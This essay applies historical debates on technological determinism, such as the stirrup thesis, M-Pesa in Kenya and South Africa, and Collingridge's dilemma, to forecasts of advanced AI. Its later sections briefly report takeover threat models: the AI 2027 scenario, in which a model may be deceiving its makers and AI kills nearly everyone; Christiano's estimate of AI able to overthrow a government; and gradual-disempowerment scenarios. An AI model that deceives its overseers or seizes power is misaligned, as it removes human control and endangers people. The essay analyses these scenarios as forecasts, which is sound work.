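The medieval historian Lynn White made the most famous determinist argument in *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962). He argued that the stirrup reached the Franks, who ruled much of western Europe, in the early eighth century. With stirrups, a rider could tuck a lance under one arm and strike with the horse's full momentum. But warhorses and armour were expensive, and White reckoned that equipping one man cost about as much as twenty oxen. In White's account, the Frankish ruler Charles Martel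 therefore seized church land and gave it to men who promised to fight on horseback, and feudal society grew out of this need to pay for cavalry.

Critics attacked almost every step of White's argument. Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton complained in 1963 that he had drawn large conclusions from very little evidence. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Martel fought mainly sieges and infantry battles, where cavalry charges were of little use. Archaeologists have found few Frankish stirrups from Martel's lifetime, and pictures suggest that the tucked lance became common only around the end of the eleventh century.

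White was less of a determinist than his reputation suggests. He wrote that a new device only opens a door, and pointed out that the Anglo-Saxons had stirrups and still fought on foot. The cruder determinism came from readers such as Marshall McLuhan, who, according to Chandler, took White to have shown that inventions like the horse collar quickly led to the modern world.

### What the critics put in its place

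In *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985), MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman object that determinists treat technology as something that arrives from outside society. In one chapter of their collection, Ruth Schwartz Cowan examines why refrigerators came to use electric compressors, which hum, even though gas refrigerators were silent and had few moving parts to break. She argues that the electric compressor won in the United States largely because its makers, such as General Electric, had far more money to spend on development and advertising. As with the choice of power reactors, the social setting helped determine the technical trajectory that forecasters would later extrapolate.

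In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), the historian David Edgerton argues that historians pay too much attention to inventions and too little to what people use. Steam power, for example, was relatively more important in 1900 than in 1800, when it was newer. The world has made more bicycles than cars each year since the late 1960s, and Edgerton thinks horses did more for Nazi conquest than the V-2 rocket. Studying use also draws attention to alternatives. There are several ways to generate electricity or cut metal, so the effect of any one invention depends on how much better it is than the next-best method.

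Edgerton also collects old forecasts that a technology would bring world peace. At various times people predicted this of railways, steamships, radio, aeroplanes, ironclad battleships and high explosives. They predicted it of bombers until the middle of 1945, and then of the atomic bomb. Since the forecasters reached the same social conclusion about quite different technologies, they probably did not get it from the technology.

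Use is a poor measure of some technologies' importance, however. Governments have planned around the atomic bomb for eighty years, even though only one country has ever dropped one on an enemy, and it did so only twice.

### Momentum and competition

In an essay in *Does Technology Drive History?* (edited by Smith, 1994), the historian Thomas Hughes takes a position between the determinists and their critics. He argues that society shapes a technological system while it is young, and that the system increasingly shapes society as it grows. He calls this momentum. It comes from money already spent, and from the engineers, managers and officials whose careers depend on the system.

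Hughes had described an example in 1969. Before the First World War, the German chemical company BASF learned to make ammonia at very high pressure. After the war its engineers used the same skills to make methanol, and then petrol from coal. By the early 1930s petrol from crude oil was so cheap that the coal version could not compete. IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, had invested too much to give up easily. In December 1933 it signed an agreement in which the Nazi government, which wanted fuel for a war, guaranteed the price. Hughes thought the company's commitment to the process helped draw it towards the regime.

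Momentum helps forecasters somewhat with established systems, because large ones rarely change direction quickly. It does not help with a technology that has not arrived, because no plants have been built for it and no careers depend on it yet.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe offers a more general mechanism in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He accepts that people choose how to use technology, but argues that military and economic competition limits which choices last. States that reject a powerful weapon or a productive industry risk losing to those that adopt it, so the surviving states become more alike over time, even if people in each state are free to choose.

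Suppose that in each generation a state without some decisive technology has a 20 per cent chance of being conquered or having to copy its rivals. After ten generations, or about 250 years, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of these states would still be independent and without the technology. An observer could be fairly confident of that long-run result and still know little about what would happen in any particular decade.

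Dafoe's mechanism should be weak where competition is weak, and Japan's history with firearms fits this. Japanese armies used firearms on a large scale in the late sixteenth century. Japan then did little to improve them during more than two centuries of peace and near-isolation, but rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853. The spread of nuclear weapons fits less well, since Sweden gave up its programme even though it had no ally to protect it. Competition may well explain why several great powers have nuclear weapons, but it explains less about why many other countries that could have built them did not.

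### One payment system in Kenya and South Africa

A better test is to follow one technology into two societies. M-Pesa is a service for sending money by text message from a basic mobile phone. A customer gives cash to a shopkeeper who acts as an agent, then sends the credit to another phone. The recipient collects cash from another agent. The British company Vodafone developed M-Pesa, and phone companies that Vodafone owned or part-owned launched it in Kenya in March 2007 and in South Africa in August 2010.

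| | Kenya | South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Safaricom | Vodacom, with Nedbank |
| Adults with a bank account before launch | about 1 in 5 | more than half |
| Take-up | about 9 million customers in under three years | about 76,000 active users after nearly six years, against a target of 10 million in three |
| Outcome | a major part of the financial system | closed in June 2016 |

The economists William Jack and Tavneet Suri found that when Kenyan households without M-Pesa had a shock, such as illness or a failed harvest, their consumption fell by about 7 per cent. Households with M-Pesa did not cut back, apparently because relatives could send them money. In 2016 Suri and Jack estimated that the service had lifted 194,000 households, or 2 per cent of the country's total, out of poverty.

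Much of the difference between the two countries comes from the setting. Many Kenyans who worked in cities supported families in the countryside and had been sending them cash with friends or bus drivers. Most South Africans could already use a bank. South African law also allowed only banks to take deposits, so Vodacom needed a partner bank. Kenya's central bank let Safaricom run the service itself as long as customers' money stayed in a trust account.

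Other explanations are possible. Safaricom had more than 70 per cent of Kenya's mobile customers, while Vodacom had about half of South Africa's. Safaricom may also have recruited and supplied its agents better. And a payment network becomes more useful as more people join, so a small early advantage can become a very large one. M-Pesa is famous because of what happened in Kenya, and a comparison that starts with an extreme success will usually make the setting look more important than it is.

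Few people in Tanzania had bank accounts either, but M-Pesa spread much more slowly there at first. Fourteen months after its launch in April 2008, it had about 280,000 users, compared with 2.7 million in Kenya at the same stage, although Tanzania had slightly more people. A lack of bank accounts was therefore not enough to produce Kenya's result. However, a forecast based on Tanzania's first year would have been badly wrong, because by 2014 about a third of Tanzanian adults had a mobile-money account of some kind, according to the World Bank.

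Different kinds of company provided the service in different countries, though a determinist could reasonably say that the technology had much the same effect everywhere in the end. South African banks and supermarkets offered their own cheap transfers, so people there could also send money home. In Kenya, a phone company came to run a large part of the payment system, which nobody could have predicted from the text-messaging software. Even Vodafone, which designed the 2005 Kenyan pilot for repaying small loans, did not foresee that customers would mainly use it to send each other money.

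### Collingridge's dilemma

In October 1972 the United States set up an Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on the probable effects of new technology until Congress closed it in 1995. White (1974), in *Technology Assessment from the Stance of a Medieval Historian*, saw the office's creation as a sign of an ambivalence about engineering that had been rare in the West for a thousand years.

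David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why such an office has a hard job. While a technology is new, governments could change it fairly cheaply, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Hughes's concept of momentum explains why change becomes harder over time.

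M-Pesa went from being easy to stop to being hard to stop in under two years. In early 2007, Kenya's central bank could have stopped the service by refusing permission. In December 2008, after complaints from the banks, the finance minister ordered an audit. By then the service had about five million customers, and closing it would have cut many of them off from their families' money. The audit found no serious problem.

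The dilemma is a tendency, and neither half always holds. Some effects can be foreseen early. Oil companies began selling petrol with added lead in 1923, and in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the poisoning would be so gradual that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. He could not prove the harm, and the companies selling the fuel had money and influence with the government. The United States finished removing lead from ordinary petrol in 1996. Technologies already in wide use can also sometimes be restricted. Industry had depended for decades on chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, when chemists warned in 1974 that they might damage the ozone layer. Governments still agreed to restrict them in 1987, partly because manufacturers could make substitutes.

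Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, and keeping alternatives alive, instead of trying to forecast better. A rough calculation shows why this can be worth paying for. Let c be the cost of changing a technology now, C the cost of changing it later, and p the probability that a change will turn out to be necessary. Leaving aside any harm done in the meantime, an early change is worth its cost if:

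c < p × C

As in Brodie's argument about retaliation, a small probability is enough if the later harm would be large. The forecaster needs to know only that the risk is not negligible, not what will happen.

But c must include the benefits that an early restriction would prevent, and these depend on the setting too. Allowing only banks to take deposits probably did South Africans little harm, because most already had bank accounts. The same rule in Kenya might have stopped M-Pesa before anyone knew what it would be useful for.

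## What does the argument imply for forecasts of advanced AI?

Writers on advanced AI often draw on the history of fission. Tom Chivers, whose UnHerd essay describes the layperson of the early 1930s, applies it to the current dispute over AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun did much of the research behind today's AI systems. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could kill everyone, while LeCun calls the idea "preposterously ridiculous". A reader without technical training cannot settle this disagreement, just as a reader in 1933 could not choose between Soddy and Rutherford. Chivers advises both readers to be uncertain and a bit scared.

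That is reasonable advice, but Soddy and Rutherford disagreed about whether anyone could get useful energy out of atoms, which a single working reactor settled. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree partly about what very capable machines would do and whether people could control them. The answer may depend on who builds the machines and how rushed they are, so a technical demonstration would leave much of their dispute open.

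### How far does the comparison with the 1930s go?

Ord compares the history of the bomb to a traveller's account of a nearby country, which can warn of dangers but is not a map. In November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, he listed some ways the present differed from the bomb's era: the world was not on the brink of total war, the new technologies were not weapons, and companies might do much of the work governments did in the 1940s. These differences gave him hope that there would be no arms race.

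After four years, some of these claims about the setting have held up better than others. Companies do lead the work. But Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the US government now sees its AI industry as critical to military dominance, and that China is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes.

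Critics of the nuclear comparisons Hatz reviewed point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is much harder to detect than uranium, and that no event has produced a consensus about AI's dangers as Hiroshima did for the bomb. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because the differences can show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. This defence works better for policy than for forecasting, because estimating a probability requires past cases that resemble the present one, and the development of the atomic bomb is only one case.

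The biggest difference between AI and the atomic bomb for forecasting is that AI has measurable trends. Ord divides the work on the bomb into "insight", where a talented person makes sudden progress, and "grind", where money and labour produce steady progress. The discovery of fission was nearly all insight. Much of the recent progress in AI has come from training similar systems with more computing power, which is closer to grind and therefore easier to forecast, as long as somebody keeps paying for it.

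People also already use AI, so they can see its effects on offices and schools, whereas Soddy's readers could only imagine atomic energy. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, adds that AI has far lower barriers to entry than nuclear technology. A model spreads easily once its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, are released. Makrehchi nevertheless expects a few firms to dominate production, as they did in earlier waves of computing. In 1945 only the country that could build the bomb could use it, but a forecaster of AI has to consider separately who will build the best systems and who will have access to them.

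The idea of arrival fits AI less well than it fits the bomb. The bomb had one main purpose and was first tested on a known date. AI has many purposes and may become good enough for each in a different year, so two forecasters can agree about the technology and still disagree about whether advanced AI has arrived.

### How soon do forecasters expect it?

Some of the most direct evidence comes from companies that use AI to do AI research, since success there could speed up everything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. The estimate covers only delegated tasks, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), so it also reflects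 what researchers think an agent can handle. If researchers delegate harder work as their trust grows, the figure will understate progress.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex tasks in inference coding (writing the software that runs a finished model).

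*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested something closer to scientific judgement by comparing AI models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

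If efficiency kept doubling every three months for two more years, it would grow by a factor of 256. Ten months of data can't support such a forecast. In the random-walk model that Farmer and Lafond tested, even with one observation a month, about 70 per cent of the variance in the error of a two-year forecast would come from error in estimating the growth rate.

Several prominent researchers have given dates or probabilities for advanced AI. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance that "minimal AGI", a system that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, will arrive before 2028 (Digg, 2026, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*). Another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, uses a more demanding definition and expects AGI within three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Two podcast interviews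 add estimates for superintelligence, AI that is far more capable than people. One is with Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, who recently joined OpenAI's board (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In the other, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, talks to Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

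| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | minimal AGI before 2028 | over 50%, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | AGI | within two to three years |
| Christiano | AI able to overthrow the government within a year, if nothing slows progress | 1 in 3 |
| Kokotajlo | an "intelligence explosion" that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | over 50% |
| Erdil | the same | about 20% |

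Erdil is the most cautious of the five, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about a possible feedback loop in which better AI does AI research more efficiently, producing still better AI on a fixed stock of chips. If the loop is strong, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil does not think there is enough evidence to expect this.

Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Sceptics have good reason to distrust companies' predictions about their own products, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they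 expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd's own extrapolation of existing trends, made in March 2025, was also too slow.

This result supports taking technical trends seriously, but all these forecasts covered the same companies during the same investment boom, so they are closer to one test than to many. If investors had lost interest in 2025, forecasts that now look too conservative might have looked too aggressive.

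Legg's forecast is older than the others. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. If it arrives around then, his will be one of the best long-range technology forecasts on record. The third premise, that the date depends on things outside the technical trajectory, therefore looks weaker for AI than it did for the bomb.

### What would a correct date leave open?

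A reader who believed Legg in 2011 would have had a date for advanced AI but very little idea of its social setting. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of today's leading AI companies, did not exist yet. The United States had not restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and few politicians had any view about AI.

Nobody can say with confidence who will hold the technology, even though it may be only a year or two away. Christiano thinks that China could steal a superintelligent system from an American company in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The American companies might then be unable to slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He wants them to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their model weights and research secrets. Ord's account of Soviet spying supports this concern, since the Manhattan Project was far more secretive than any AI company and still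 leaked. Whether the leader keeps its lead depends partly on physical security, staff vetting and foreign intelligence services, and a graph of AI performance shows none of these.

It is also unclear how much control governments will take over AI. American fission research began in universities, and the army took charge about three and a half years after fission was discovered. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI. A government in charge of such a programme might keep its best systems for military and intelligence work, while a company has a reason to sell its own.

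The mood at the time matters too. A state that fears it is about to lose a war will probably take risks with a new system that it would not take in peacetime.

Finally, forecasts have to consider which laws will apply. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose mandatory safety rules. Pachocki published this view the same weekend that OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research. So someone who can see the technical trajectory as clearly as anyone considers its pace a matter of choice. The companies still might not slow down, since each may fear that the others won't.

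### How much of the trend is money?

In AI, the social setting also determines much of the technical trajectory. So far the trajectory has been treated as something a forecaster can identify first and then place in a setting.

Two estimates published in 2024 by the research group Epoch AI give an idea of how much. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year, while the cost of training the most expensive ones had grown about 2.4-fold a year. Taking 4.5 for the growth in computing power, constant spending would have left a growth rate of:

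4.5 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 1.9 a year

Over four years, computing power would then have grown about 12-fold (using the unrounded rate) instead of 410-fold. The two estimates cover somewhat different sets of models, so the comparison is rough. It may understate the role of money, because large orders also encouraged chipmakers to develop better chips.

Money also affects the use of AI in research. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. At the median rate, a researcher would use $600,000 of AI over 250 working days a year. A university with the same models would get much less help from them.

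A single company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, largely in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or war there could change the global trend in AI within months, and data on past AI performance would not help anyone predict such a conflict. Some works in Hatz's review propose that governments control the supply of chips much as they control uranium and plutonium, because chips are physical objects with few suppliers. The comparison is limited because chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder for inspectors to detect, and because a model trained on them can be copied.

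The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said his company had never been short of money and its real problem was the chip ban. Chinese engineers read much of the same research as American engineers but cannot train models on the same scale. A forecaster therefore needs at least two trajectories, and the gap between them depends partly on US export policy.

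A technological determinist could reply, with some justification, that technical progress drives investment and policy. Investors pay for larger training runs because earlier ones produced better models, and governments restrict chips because the chips have become so useful. A forecaster can therefore infer something about future budgets from the technical trajectory, but not how long investors will wait for a profit or how two rival governments will respond to each other.

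### Does a short horizon weaken the argument?

If advanced AI is only two years away, a forecaster might reasonably assume that the setting will be much like today's, probably with the same leading companies, the same major powers and most of the same laws. Suppose that each year there is a 10 per cent chance of a change large enough to make today's setting a poor guide, such as a war between great powers or a government takeover of the leading companies. The chance of no such change is then 81 per cent over two years (0.9²) and 35 per cent over ten (0.9¹⁰), so the argument is much stronger against a ten-year forecast than a two-year one.

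The yearly risk varies, however. Europe went from peace to war within nine months of the discovery of fission. If an informed observer in December 1938 had put the yearly chance of war at 40 per cent, another invented figure, the chance of two peaceful years would have been 36 per cent. The observer would have based that estimate on newspapers, because physics journals didn't cover the risk of war. A short horizon reduces uncertainty about the social setting only when politics is fairly calm.

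July 1943, two years before the first explosion, is a fairer starting point for the comparison than December 1938, when fission had only just been discovered and the bomb was more than six years away. Someone who knew about the American programme in July 1943 and assumed that nothing would change would have correctly predicted which country would have the bomb and that it would be at war. They would have been wrong about the target and about who would decide whether to use it. By July 1945 Germany, the enemy the programme was meant to forestall, had surrendered. Roosevelt had died, and the decision belonged to Truman, who had learned the details of the project only that April.

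The approach of advanced AI may also change the social setting. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life that people's expectations of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe the bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. One proposal in Hatz's review is that rival powers deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to disable each other's AI infrastructure. If governments took this seriously, the last two years before advanced AI arrives could be the most dangerous, and an estimate of yearly risk based on quieter times would be too low.

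The speed of the feedback loop between AI and AI research also affects how easily the social setting can be forecast and how much its details matter. If ten years of progress took six months, governments would have little time to change their laws or alliances, so the setting at the start would be easy to forecast. But small facts about it, such as which company was three months ahead, could have enormous consequences. In a slower transition, each such fact would matter less, but the setting would have years to change. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about a technical question, but the answer affects how much a forecaster needs to know about politics.

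### Forecasters who put the politics in

Some forecasters already include the social setting. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. China steals the weights of one of its models, and the US government becomes more and more involved. After a leak reveals that the newest model may be deceiving its makers, a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending they carry on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the other the committee slows down and people keep control, though a small group holds great power.

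Both endings start from the same technology, so the scenario illustrates the first premise. The AI Futures Project has since published another scenario, *AI 2040*.

A vivid scenario can also mislead readers. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second group's average was more than three times as high, although two events together cannot be more likely than one alone. Adding politics to a forecast makes it more useful to a planner but less likely to come true exactly as written, and readers tend to notice only the first effect. *AI 2027* is therefore better evidence that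 a committee's decision could matter than that such a committee will exist.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think scenarios of this kind put too much weight on capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

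The history of electricity gives the argument some support. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that American factories were slow to benefit from it. Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share passed half in the early 1920s, after owners had learned to redesign their buildings around them. OpenAI's uneven results also fit the view that a high average score does not turn smoothly into useful work. *TasteVal* is some evidence against a growing gap, because the model beat experts at designing experiments. However, the tasks must have had measurable results, or no one could have compared efficiency.

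If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, AI's main effects will come later than the dates in the table. AI that arrives in 2028 might not have its main effects until 2040, after several elections and perhaps a war or a financial crisis. Their position therefore strengthens the case against forecasting from the technology alone, even if the technical forecasts are exactly right.

Makrehchi suggests a test that bears on this disagreement. AI is following the usual path of a new technology if labour markets, schools and legal systems adapt to it within years, but the comparison with electricity fails if AI overwhelms them within months. A government that waited for the result would have very little time to act on it.

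Jedlička criticises a different group of forecasters, who expect AI to harm society gradually. In one scenario, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI slowly replaces people in the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. In another, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, smaller harms such as manipulation and surveillance build on each other until society collapses. Both scenarios cover much more than technology, but Jedlička thinks they are basically deterministic because their feedback loops only make matters worse and people never organise serious opposition. He would expect protest, political conflict and very different responses in different countries.

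This is a fair complaint about the scenarios as forecasts, because people have often resisted new technologies. But Kulveit and colleagues have an answer. Governments have listened to ordinary people partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service. If AI can supply these, strikes and boycotts put much less pressure on governments, and even widespread opposition may fail. Jedlička shows that the future could unfold in more ways than the gradual scenarios describe. He gives no probabilities for them, so forecasters cannot use his paper to judge whether gradual decline is still the most likely outcome.

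### What a conditional forecast looks like

Christiano's estimate is already a conditional forecast, because the one-in-three chance applies only if nothing slows progress. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that companies or governments do slow progress this year, and that the chance of superintelligence within the year would then be 5 per cent. Both figures are invented. Averaged over the two settings, the chance is:

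0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.22

Someone who sees only the 22 per cent cannot tell whether it reflects doubts about the technology or confidence in politicians. The separate figures show where two people disagree. A technical sceptic would dispute the 33 per cent, and someone who thinks governments never act in time would dispute the 40 per cent.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead planners about whether a policy helps. Governments would be most likely to slow AI down after something alarming had happened, so disasters might be more common in futures with a slowdown than in futures without one, even if slowing down always helped. Similarly, people who have just seen a doctor are sicker on average than people who have not. A planner needs to know what would happen if the government chose to slow down, other things being equal, so the forecaster has to ask that question and hold fixed what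 the government knew beforehand.

Conditional forecasts are also hard to score. If companies slow down next year, nobody will learn whether Christiano's estimate was right. Forecasters can partly get round this by making conditional predictions about smaller events that happen repeatedly, such as how long a rival takes to match a new model, depending on whether the rival can buy the best chips. Erdil's predictions for 2027, by contrast, are easy to check. He expects AI that can beat any video game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. But these predictions are about capability, so they would reveal little about the effect of the social setting.

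Some advice applies under several forecasts. Kokotajlo and Erdil differ by a factor of more than two on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, but they agree that if making superintelligence go well will require a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China now.
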